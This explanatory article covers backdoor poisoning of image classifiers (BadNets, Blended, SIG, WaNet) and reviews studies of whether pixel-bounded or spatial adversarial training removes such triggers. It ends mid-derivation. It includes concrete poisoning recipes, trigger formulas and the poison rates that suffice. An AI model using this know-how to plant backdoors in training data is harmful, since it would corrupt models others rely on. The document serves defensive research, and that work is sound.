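# Adversarial training with spatial perturbations as a defense against patch-based backdoors, and hybrid training against several backdoor types

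## Backdoor triggers and adversarial training explained

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored traffic-sign detector in *BadNets*. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a detector trained on untampered data. But when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

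Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against a different attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input when the model is used. The change can be too small for a person to see and still make the model misclassify the input. Adversarial training counters this by training the model on such altered images with their correct labels. Because this teaches the model to keep the same answer when an image changes slightly, several groups have asked whether it also stops a model from learning a backdoor trigger. Nearly all of their experiments use image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on whether the training alters pixel values or pixel positions.

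### Poisoning a training set

CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of these experiments, has 50,000 training photographs of 32×32 pixels, 5,000 for each of ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. Suppose an attacker wants to control when a model outputs "bird". The attacker takes a few dozen photographs of other things, paints a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard over one corner of each, changes their labels to "bird" and returns them to the training set. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that about 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

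A few poisoned images are enough because nothing in them except the trigger fits the label. When a frog with a checkerboard on it is labeled "bird", the label conflicts with what the model learns from the other frogs, and the checkerboard is the only easy feature that explains the difference. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters had specialized in detecting the trigger.

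Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the patch operation as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, t is an image containing the trigger, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. In the running example, m is 1 at nine of the 1,024 pixel positions, so the trigger replaces those nine pixels and the rest of the image is unchanged.

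This version of the attack uses dirty labels, in which the attacker relabels the triggered images. The wrong labels can reveal the poisoning. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 images, then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to find the 300 images with the least plausible labels. About 20 of these were poisoned, and many of those were plainly mislabeled.

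Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Such attacks are much harder to make work, because a model can recognize a correctly labeled bird by its appearance, so training does little to make it rely on the checkerboard. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. Clean-label papers often report the poisoned share of the target class, whereas the poison rate is the share of the whole training set. Poisoning a quarter of one CIFAR-10 class therefore gives a poison rate of 2.5%.

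Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define the latter as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

where f is the model, T adds the trigger and y is the true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that really are birds. With them included, a perfectly clean model would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Even with them left out, zero is not quite the floor. A model with 80% clean accuracy gets a fifth of its images wrong, and if those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 2% of the other images land in "bird" with no backdoor at all.

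### The standard attacks

Six attacks recur in the experiments. Gao and colleagues divide them by how much of the image the trigger touches.

BadNets, Label-Consistent and Trojan are patch-based attacks. BadNets is the plain stamp from the running example, and researchers use it with dirty or clean labels. The Label-Consistent attack, from Turner and colleagues, gets clean labels to work by making the bird photographs hard to recognize before adding the trigger. The attacker perturbs each photograph enough to mislead a separately trained model, but not enough to make a person doubt the label. Seventy-five such images gave more than 50% success for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also copied the trigger into all four corners, because the random flips and small crops of ordinary training had made a single-corner trigger nearly useless in their clean-label attack.

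The Trojan attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, starts from an existing model. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the attacker picks a region of the image and some neurons that respond strongly to it, computes a pattern that excites those neurons, and retrains a few layers on artificial images containing the pattern.

The other three are whole-image attacks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the Blended attack, which lays a faint second picture over the first:

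x̃ = (1 − α)x + αt

The trigger t may be a cartoon of Hello Kitty or random noise, and α sets its strength; Gao and colleagues mostly use 0.1. Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 80% with 115 blended images in a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000. The attacker can also blend the trigger faintly during training, to escape notice, and more strongly at test time.

SIG, which some papers call SIN, adds a wave of brightness. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, give the value to add at row i and column j as

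v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where m here is the number of columns, f the number of cycles across the image and Δ the height of the wave. On traffic signs they used six cycles and a height of 20 on the 0–255 brightness scale. They kept the labels clean and paid for it in volume: in their digit experiments, which used a brightness ramp in place of the wave, success fell off quickly once they poisoned less than 20% of the target class.

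*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp of the image as its trigger instead of an added pattern. To create the warp, Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse grid, 4×4 in their experiments, and smooth them into a displacement for every pixel. They apply the same warp to every image they poison. Their first models learned to detect pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with other random warps and correct labels, which forced the model to respond only to the chosen warp.

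### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss, a measure of error, small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting an opponent inside that search:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over x′ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) of ℓ( f_θ(x′ᵢ), yᵢ )

B(xᵢ) is the set of permitted alterations of image xᵢ, and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted version of the image on which the current model has the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

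Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The procedure usually starts at a random point in the permitted set and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the resulting image is outside the permitted set, the procedure replaces it with the nearest permitted image. It repeats this update several times, and the model trains on the final image with the original label. Mądry and colleagues found that different random starts reached nearly the same loss on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the method comes close to the true worst case for changes to pixel values.

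### Three kinds of permitted change

The perturbation budget ε sets the size of B(x), and its meaning depends on how one measures distance between images. Under the L∞ measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Budgets are fractions of the brightness scale, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The L2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others barely change. Gao and colleagues tried L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and L2 budgets from 64/255 to 512/255.

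In the running example, painting black or white over mid-gray changes a value by half the scale, about 128/255, which is eight times the largest L∞ budget. The L2 distance over nine pixels with three color values each is 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6, which also exceeds the largest L2 budget of about 2.0. By contrast, a blended trigger with α = 0.1 changes each value by at most about 25/255, and most by less.

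Spatial perturbations leave the palette alone and move the pixels. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, start from the observation that shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large L2 distance although it looks the same to a person. Their attack gives every pixel i of the new image its own displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), which points to the place in the old image from which it takes its value. The full collection of displacements is a flow field. The place usually falls between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear resampling, an average of the four surrounding pixels q weighted by closeness:

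x′ᵢ = Σ_q x_q (1 − |u − u_q|)(1 − |v − v_q|)

where (u, v) is the source location. A half-pixel sideways shift therefore turns the inside of a black-and-white checkerboard gray. The formula also has usable gradients, so a trainer can search for harmful displacements much as for harmful pixel values.

Xiao and colleagues penalize neighboring pixels for moving differently, which keeps the distortion smooth, but they set no hard limit on the displacements. Even with this penalty, their attack fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network in 99.56% of attempts. Shifting the whole image would incur no penalty, but *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow attacks tend to shuffle pixels within small regions.

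An affine transformation is more rigid. Six numbers determine where every pixel goes:

u′ = a₁u + a₂v + a₃  and  v′ = b₁u + b₂v + b₃

Together they cover shifts, rotations, stretching and slanting. Setting a₁ and b₂ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the identity transformation, which leaves the image unchanged. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about three pixels alone reduced the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 93% to 3%. They also found that a classifier robust to changed pixel values is not necessarily robust to these movements.

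They also found that, for rotations and shifts, following the gradient often stops at a poor local maximum of the loss, while trying every combination on a grid finds much more damaging distortions. Gao and colleagues use gradient steps for their spatial adversarial training, so the "worst-case" distortions they train on are probably damaging but usually not the worst possible.

Gao and colleagues define the spatial budget as the largest permitted difference between any parameter of the transformation and its identity value, and they vary it from 0.025 to 0.1. In the 2023 journal version, they describe the parameters as affine when they generate random distortions but as a flow field when they present their combined method. The difference matters for a trigger in a corner. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as in the PyTorch routine that Nguyen and Tran use, a budget of 0.025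 lets a flow field move any pixel by up to 0.4 pixels in each direction. The same budget on six affine parameters allows 0.4 pixels at the center but up to 1.2 at the corners, where changes to three parameters add up.

### Why a trigger might survive

The argument for adversarial training as a backdoor defense is that a trigger is a change to an image, so a model that has learned to ignore changes should ignore the trigger too. But in 2017, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a problem even if adversarial inputs were solved, because the purpose of a neural network is to detect particular properties of an image and act on them.

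The min-max objective can reinforce a backdoor because it also applies to the poisoned images, which the trainer cannot tell apart from the clean ones. Given a frog with a checkerboard and the label "bird", the inner maximization searches the neighborhood of the triggered image, and the outer minimization trains the model to predict "bird" throughout that neighborhood. If the checkerboard remains recognizable after every permitted perturbation, the model learns to detect it even in perturbed images.

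Clean frog images could counteract the backdoor if adding the trigger were a permitted change. The inner search could then add the checkerboard to any clean frog, and the model would be trained to label the result "frog". Because clean frogs far outnumber poisoned ones, this training should override the backdoor. But the checkerboard lies well outside the usual L∞ budgets, so the clean images don't have this effect. A spatial perturbation can instead break the link between trigger and label by distorting the checkerboard on the poisoned images. For patch triggers, Gao and colleagues report that moderate L∞ budgets strengthen the backdoor, while spatial training largely removes it.

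## How pixel-bounded adversarial training strengthened patch triggers

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with L∞ adversarial training. On all three datasets, the trigger worked more often on the adversarially trained network.

### The clean-label sticker experiment

Their trigger was a small sticker in the bottom-right corner. It measured 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28×28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, and 21×21 pixels on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the labels clean and changed nothing else in each image. They did not use the Label-Consistent attack, which would have been stronger, because it adds its own adversarial perturbations, which might have interfered with the training method under test.

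They poisoned 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. On CIFAR-10 that is half of the class, twice the share at which Turner and colleagues' plain clean-label attack mostly failed. On ImageNet, half of one class is only about 0.05% of the training set. The L∞ budget was 0.3 of the brightness scale on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | ASR |
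|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Given the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy, ordinary mistakes would produce an ASR of only about 2%, so they can't explain the increase. On ImageNet, a trigger that barely worked after standard training succeeded on two thirds of images after adversarial training.

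Weaker attacks gained as well. Each cell below gives the ASR after standard training and then after adversarial training.

| Change to the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 trigger | 15% → 62.5% | 47.1% → 99.9% |
| Single-pixel trigger | 12.2% → 57% | 31.1% → 69.8% |
| Trigger in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% |
| 1% poison rate | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% |

In their supplement, Weng and colleagues varied the adversarial training. The ASR stayed at 100% when they doubled the CIFAR-10 budget to 16/255, and it was 99.9% with an L2 budget. A method that uses less compute by taking a single gradient step raised the ASR less, to 83.7%.

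Weng and colleagues' test of certified training is evidence against the explanation that projected gradient descent missed the harmful perturbations. The method they tested, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network layer by layer and trains on the resulting worst-case bound. If the bound is good enough for an image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it. On MNIST, certified training raised the attack success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, the rate rose from 81.8% to 100%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 50.8%.

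The figures for standard training are unstable. The CIFAR-10 network in the certified experiment reached 81.8% ASR with 0.5% of the data poisoned, whereas the network in the main experiment reached 15.2% with 1%. Doubling the number of filters in the ImageNet network raised its ASR under standard training from 3.9% to 16.8%. Weng and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, only one figure per setting, so the exact size of each increase is unreliable. Still, adversarial training raised ASR in every comparison, and most of the increases are large.

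### Robust features

Weng and colleagues explain the result by the kind of feature each network uses. A robust feature still predicts the label after any permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature also predicts the label, often very well, but a small change to the pixels can erase or reverse it. Standard training uses both. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features, because the inner maximization can change them to increase the loss, so the network is left with fewer useful cues.

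An L∞ perturbation can't hide the sticker, which appears only on target-class images and so predicts the class perfectly in the training data. This matters most when the poisoned images are correctly labeled, because a normally trained network can recognize them without the sticker and learns to rely on it only weakly. The Label-Consistent attack makes its bird photographs harder to recognize so that the network relies more on the sticker. Adversarial training does the same to every image at every training step, with no extra work by the attacker.

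As evidence, Weng and colleagues compare saliency maps from a normally trained and an adversarially trained network, using one clean and one poisoned ImageNet photograph. These maps show how strongly a network's prediction responds to a small change in each pixel. The adversarially trained network's maps follow features a person would recognize. This fits the explanation, but two photographs are a small sample, and the maps don't measure how much of the decision depends on the sticker.

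Some of their other results fit this explanation less neatly. They also tested a "channel" trigger, which sets the blue values in a small region to zero. They regard this trigger as non-robust from a human point of view, but adversarial training still raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This is consistent with the explanation if "robust" is defined by the perturbation budget rather than by human eyesight. A blue value that drops from 128 to 0 has changed by sixteen times the budget, even if the result looks faint. The results for feature denoising, a set of extra layers meant to suppress adversarial noise, are harder to explain. Without adversarial training, these layers left the CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under attack, yet the ASR rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. Something other than adversarial robustness must have made the sticker easier to learn in that case.

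NeurIPS's meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) questioned the framing and argued that the findings are clearer as a claim about features, namely that robust models rely on different ones and so tend to pick up triggers that agree with the class label. This reading is narrower than a general trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness, and it fits the experiments better because all of the main ones used clean labels. The broader version has still spread, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites Weng and colleagues among five papers for the observation that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors.

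### Detecting and repairing the backdoor

Adversarial training also changed how well other defenses worked. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for poisoned images by their unusual activations inside a trained network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network attacked with the clean-label sticker, poisoned images made up 50.1% of the images the first method removed when the poison rate was 5%, 10.6% when it was 1%, and 5.2% when it was 0.5%. At those rates, 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class was poisoned, so removing images from the class at random would have done about as well. The second method's results were almost the same.

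Neural Cleanse, a defense based on trigger reversal, was more effective on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones. It searches a finished model for a pattern that pushes images of any class toward one label. It then adds that pattern to images with other labels and fine-tunes the model on them, so that the pattern stops being useful for prediction. Against a complex watermark spread over the image, it lowered the ASR on normally trained networks only from 99.7% to 39.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 39.8% on ImageNet. On adversarially trained networks, it lowered the ASR from 92.7% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.7% to 4.0% on ImageNet, and the pattern it recovered on ImageNet resembled the real trigger.

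Weng and colleagues therefore suggest pairing adversarial training with trigger reversal. However, they used dirty-label poison for the normally trained networks and clean-label poison for the adversarially trained ones, so some of the improvement may come from the difference in labeling.

### How much contrast a pixel budget can remove

An L∞ perturbation with a small budget barely changes a patch. In a checkerboard of black pixels at 0 and white pixels at 255, a budget of 8/255 can at most raise every black pixel to 8 and lower every white pixel to 247. This shrinks the difference between them from 255 to 239, or by about 6%. A budget of 16/255 shrinks it by about 13%. Turning the checkerboard uniformly gray would require a budget of about 128/255.

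A patch trigger remains detectable even under MNIST's much larger perturbation limit. A change of up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale can raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7, which removes 60% of the contrast. But the corners of digit images are nearly always black, so a network that checks whether a corner pixel is brighter than 0.5 can still distinguish a white mark from an empty corner under any allowed perturbation.

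The number of changed pixels doesn't affect this calculation, because the L∞ measure depends only on the largest change to any pixel. One pixel that flips from black to white is as far outside the budget as a whole checkerboard. This helps explain how a single-pixel trigger could survive adversarial training.

A blended trigger with α = 0.1, by contrast, changes no pixel by more than about 25/255. Where the original image and the trigger image differ by 80 brightness steps or fewer, the change is at most 8/255, and a standard perturbation can cancel it completely. If the values in both images were spread evenly and independently over the scale, this would be true of just over half of the pixel values. Where the difference is largest, the perturbation can still remove about a third of the trigger.

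The arithmetic explains less about very large perturbation budgets. Gao and colleagues, who poisoned a tenth as many images, found that the strengthening effect reverses near 16/255, even though a checkerboard keeps 87% of its contrast at that budget.

### When adversarial robustness limits a backdoor

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, state the condition under which adversarial robustness does guarantee protection. They call the set of permitted perturbations S and write g(x; Δ) for image x with trigger Δ added. They assume that the trigger is itself a permitted perturbation:

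g(x; Δ) − x ∈ S for every clean image x

The backdoor risk R_bd is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger, which is the ASR. The adversarial risk R_adv is the share of those same images for which at least one permitted perturbation causes a wrong answer. Their Proposition 1 is then

R_bd ≤ R_adv

To prove this, suppose the model labels a frog "bird" once the checkerboard is added. The checkerboard is a permitted perturbation, so the frog has at least one permitted perturbation that causes an error. Every image that counts toward the left side therefore also counts toward the right side.

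Patches far exceed the assumed limit on pixel changes. Wei and colleagues measured 3×3 patches of various brightnesses on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest pixel change averaged between 0.31 and 0.67 of the scale, compared with about 0.03 for a budget of 8/255.

The certificate for Weng and colleagues' MNIST network covered 84.1% of test images, so permitted perturbations could cause errors on at most 15.9% of them. The sticker succeeded on 92.4%, so by the proposition it must have exceeded the budget.

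Even where the assumption holds, the bound can be almost uninformative, because an adversarial risk close to 100% is compatible with any ASR. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model with adversarial training and found a gap of 96 percentage points between the two risks.

### Why poisoned labels leave the question open

Proposition 1 concerns a trained model's errors on clean images with correct labels. A trainer with a poisoned dataset can't minimize those errors, because some of the labels are false or, with clean-label poison, because the sticker predicts the class in that dataset.

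In a dirty-label attack, a clean image of a frog is labeled "frog", and an otherwise identical image with a trigger is labeled "bird". Adversarial training teaches the model to predict "frog" for every image within ε of the first and "bird" for every image within ε of the second. These two neighborhoods overlap if no pixel differs by more than 2ε between the two images. Images in the overlap would need both labels, so no model can satisfy the objective, and the model will probably learn "frog" because clean images are far more numerous. If the trigger changes any pixel by more than 2ε, the neighborhoods are separate, and a backdoored model can satisfy both requirements. A budget of 8/255 therefore creates a conflict only for triggers that change each pixel by at most 16/255.

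Clean-label poison doesn't create this conflict, because a bird image with the trigger added is still correctly labeled as a bird. Adversarial training on clean frog images can then fully counteract the backdoor only if the whole trigger fits within the perturbation bound ε.

The search may also miss a trigger that it could reach. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) applied the usual untargeted form of projected gradient descent to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The attack caused many errors, but they did not favor the backdoor's target class. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a trigger that is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. On three network architectures, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack but did not reduce the ASR.

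Two results from Wei and colleagues suggest how much the labels matter. When they adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network on data with 10% dirty-label BadNets poison and a budget of 8/255, the ASR was 93.5%, compared with 95.0% under standard training. But when they applied ordinary adversarial training on a few clean images to a backdoored network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the BadNets ASR fell from 100% to 2.5%. The comparison is loose because the second experiment also used a larger budget, 0.2 of the pixel scale, and started from a trained model. However, even a budget of 0.2 is too small to reproduce the patch, and the ASR still fell.

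### MNIST models that resisted the trigger

Manoj and Blum (2021) reached a much more favorable result on poisoned data in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They explain that backdoors are possible because real images never carry the trigger, so a flexible model can be correct on all of them and still give triggered images any label. They define a problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from real data, that the available models can label arbitrarily without losing accuracy on real data. In their two-class framework, a backdoor attack can succeed only if this capacity is above zero for the triggered images.

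Adversarial training removes this freedom if the permitted perturbations include the trigger. Manoj and Blum consider a trainer who knows the set of possible triggers, can minimize the worst-case error over that set exactly, and has enough data. They prove that, with high probability, either the worst-case training error is low and the model resists the backdoor, or the error stays high and the trainer can reject the dataset as corrupted.

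They tested the idea on MNIST with a neural network, for which exact minimization is infeasible. The trigger was an "X" in the top-left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, and the adversarial training budget was also 0.3. The poisoned images had dirty labels and made up as much as 30% of the training set. After standard training, the ASR was 100% at every poison rate from 5% up. After adversarial training, it stayed at or below 5% for nine of the ten target digits and reached 6% for the digit 9 at the highest poison rate.

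With "0" as the target, the adversarially trained network got 7% of its unperturbed training images wrong at a 5% poison rate, 22% at a 20% rate and 33% at a 30% rate. The error was always slightly above the share of poisoned images, which suggests that the network learned almost none of the false labels. Worst-case training error also rose, from 9% with no poison to 41% at the highest rate. A trainer who knew what error to expect would see this rise as a warning sign.

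Weng and colleagues also used MNIST, with the same budget and, in their main experiment, a poison rate that Manoj and Blum tested too.

| | Weng and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3×3 sticker, outside the budget | "X", within the budget |
| Labels | Clean | Dirty |
| Training budget | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Poison rate | 5% | 5% |
| ASR, standard training | 17.2% | 100% |
| ASR, adversarial training | 67.2% | 0–1% |

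The budget is the same in both cases, but the triggers differ in strength relative to it. The inner maximization could erase the faint "X" from a poisoned digit or add it to a clean one, but it could do neither with the sticker. Proposition 1 also applies to the "X". With "0" as the target and 5% poison, permitted perturbations caused errors on about 9% of test images, and the ASR was indeed below that.

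The labels probably contributed. With false labels, fitting the poisoned images conflicts with fitting the clean ones, a conflict that clean-label poison doesn't create. But Wei and colleagues' 93.5% on CIFAR-10 shows that false labels are not enough to defeat a strong patch. Manoj and Blum also searched harder for damaging perturbations, using 40 gradient steps and ten restarts, while Weng and colleagues used ten steps. The harder search is unlikely to matter much for the sticker, because certified training also made the sticker more effective and doesn't depend on such a search.

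On MNIST, neither group tested the faint "X" with clean labels or a full-strength sticker with false labels. Those two experiments would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the labels.

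## Spatial adversarial training against patch triggers

All the adversarial training described so far changes pixel values. Gao and colleagues suspected that the poor record of this training against backdoors came from testing too few types and sizes of perturbation. They trained networks on poisoned data with several types and sizes, and found that moving pixels removed the same patch triggers that changing pixel values strengthened. They published the work as a preprint with four attacks in 2022 and as a journal article with six in 2023.

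### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Each network was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. Gao and colleagues trained each one from scratch for 100 passes through the poisoned data, with the usual random crops and flips. Their target was class 2, which is birds in CIFAR-10. They poisoned 0.5% of the training set for the BadNets and Label-Consistent attacks, 1% for Trojan and SIG, and 5% for Blended and WaNet.

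The main test was BadNets with clean labels and a 3×3 checkerboard. It poisoned 0.5% of the training set (250 of the 5,000 bird images), a tenth of the share that Weng and colleagues poisoned in their main experiment. Under L∞ training, the attack success rate rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255, with clean accuracy at about 80%. At 16/255 the attack success rate dropped to almost zero, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Spatial training brought the attack success rate close to zero at its smallest budget, 0.025, and kept clean accuracy at about 85%. Larger spatial budgets did not make the backdoor stronger again.

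Those figures are approximate because Gao and colleagues plotted most of their results as curves. A table in their preprint gives exact numbers for one comparison:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Spatial, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |

An ASR of 3.03% is close to the 1.8% or so that ordinary mistakes would produce at this clean accuracy.

The 100% in the first row is harder to reconcile with the rest of the experiment, because L∞ training could not have strengthened clean-label BadNets if the attack already succeeded every time after standard training. Either small L∞ budgets lowered the ASR and larger ones raised it again, or the table is for a dirty-label attack. Gao and colleagues do not say which labeling they used for that table.

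The journal article describes the drop in accuracy from spatial training as slight, but in the table it is 10.6 percentage points, which triples the error rate on clean images from 5.2% to 15.8%. That is a large loss for a defense against an attack that may not have happened, though L∞ training at 16/255 lowered accuracy by about 25 points for a similar ASR.

### The reversal at large L∞ budgets

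Gao and colleagues take the drop in ASR at 16/255 as evidence that Weng and colleagues' conclusion was incomplete, because strong enough L∞ training does remove a patch backdoor. But Weng and colleagues also tried 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and their ASR stayed at 100%. They had poisoned half of the target class, whereas Gao and colleagues poisoned 5%, so the drop may happen only when few images are poisoned.

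Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) provide some support for this in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 10% with the L∞ budget fixed at 8/255, and found that adversarial training suppressed even patch triggers when the rate was low. However, their BadNets attack used dirty labels, and they did not train with budgets above 12/255.

The reversal also depends on results at the end of the tested range. Gao and colleagues tried no L∞ budget above 16/255, so they could not show whether the ASR stays low at larger budgets, and they do not explain the drop. The perturbation leaves most of the checkerboard's contrast intact, so it has not hidden the trigger. A network with 70% clean accuracy is fitting its training data poorly in general, and it may fail to learn a cue that appears on only 250 of 50,000 images.

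### Other patches, poison rates and datasets

Spatial training also removed the Label-Consistent and Trojan backdoors. Label-Consistent is the harder of the two to defend against because it makes the network rely more on the trigger and uses four copies of it.

In the journal article, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the BadNets checkerboard from 2×2 to 5×5, with dirty labels. A spatial budget of 0.05 greatly reduced the ASR across these sizes. When they varied the poison rate, budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 worked well against clean-label BadNets, but the dirty-label version required 0.075, and even that budget failed when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training set.

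Gao and colleagues respond that an attacker can rarely alter so much data, and cite an attack that succeeded with 0.01%. Their answer is reasonable for a dataset scraped from many websites, but weaker for one bought from a single supplier, who could alter any share of it. Defenses are also commonly tested at the 10% rate. Wei and colleagues used it for their dirty-label BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10, and Zhao and Wressnegger made it their default. On CIFAR-10 it amounts to 5,000 poisoned images, which equals the number of real bird images in the training set.

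The other two datasets gave the same overall pattern. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, with 500 training images in each. Gao and colleagues again used clean-label BadNets with a 3×3 checkerboard. They give the poison rate as 0.3% in the preprint and 0.5% in the journal article, which is 30% or 50% of the target class. Both shares are far above the 5% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so spatial training was effective on CIFAR-100 against a more heavily poisoned class.

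For the third dataset, they picked ten ImageNet classes at random and used a 10×10 trigger. They switched to dirty labels and a 5% poison rate because the clean-label attack succeeded less than 20% of the time even without a defense. The spatial budgets were again 0.025 to 0.1. These are probably fractions of the image's size, in which case the same budget allows more movement in a larger image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet networks, a budget of 0.025 would allow a shift of 2.8 pixels, or 28% of the trigger's width. On CIFAR-10 it would allow 0.4 pixels, or 13%, so the ImageNet experiment would have been an easier test of the defense.

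### The opposite result for whole-image triggers

Spatial training did much worse when the trigger covered the whole image, while L∞ training did much better. The table gives Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with clean-label BadNets for comparison.

| Attack | Poison rate | ASR after L∞ training | ASR after spatial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% at 12/255 | Near 0% at 0.025 |
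| Blended | 5% | 4.56% at 4/255 | About 80% |
| SIG | 1% | Near 0% at 12/255 | Backdoor remains |
| WaNet | 5% | Backdoor removed | Backdoor removed |

L∞ training at 4/255, the smallest budget, lowered the Blended attack's ASR from 98.47% to 4.56%, with clean accuracy at 87.17%. Spatial training did not remove the backdoor even at 0.1, its largest budget. When Gao and colleagues made the blended Hello Kitty picture more visible, L∞ training at 8/255 still nearly removed the backdoor up to a blending strength of 0.15. At 0.2, it greatly reduced the ASR but did not eliminate it.

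SIG was more resistant to L∞ training than Blended. Removing SIG's wave trigger required a budget of 12/255, which left clean accuracy at about 78%.

WaNet was vulnerable to both types of training. Gao and colleagues remark that researchers should judge a backdoor by how well it survives defenses as well as by how hard it is to notice. They do not explain why both types worked, but WaNet's trigger is a smooth warp, so a spatial perturbation may partly undo it on a poisoned image or add a similar warp to a clean image that still has its correct label. A spatial perturbation could also partly undo a checkerboard trigger, but it could not add one to a clean image.

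### From a warped trigger to a failed backdoor

Gao and colleagues conjecture that a worst-case warp easily distorts a patch trigger, and that a network trained on such images then keeps its prediction when the trigger appears. As evidence, they show training images in which the warp has visibly ruined the checkerboard trigger.

The min-max objective suggests how this could work. Suppose a training image shows a frog with a checkerboard and has the false label "bird", and the network has begun to associate the checkerboard with birds. While the checkerboard is intact, the network predicts "bird" and the loss is low. If a warp destroys the checkerboard, the network predicts "frog" and the loss is high. The inner maximization searches for the warp with the highest loss, so it tends to find one that damages the checkerboard.

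The gradient points in that direction too. For one pixel i of a grayscale image, the effect of a small sideways displacement on the loss is

∂ℓ/∂uᵢ = (∂ℓ/∂x′ᵢ) × (∂x′ᵢ/∂uᵢ)

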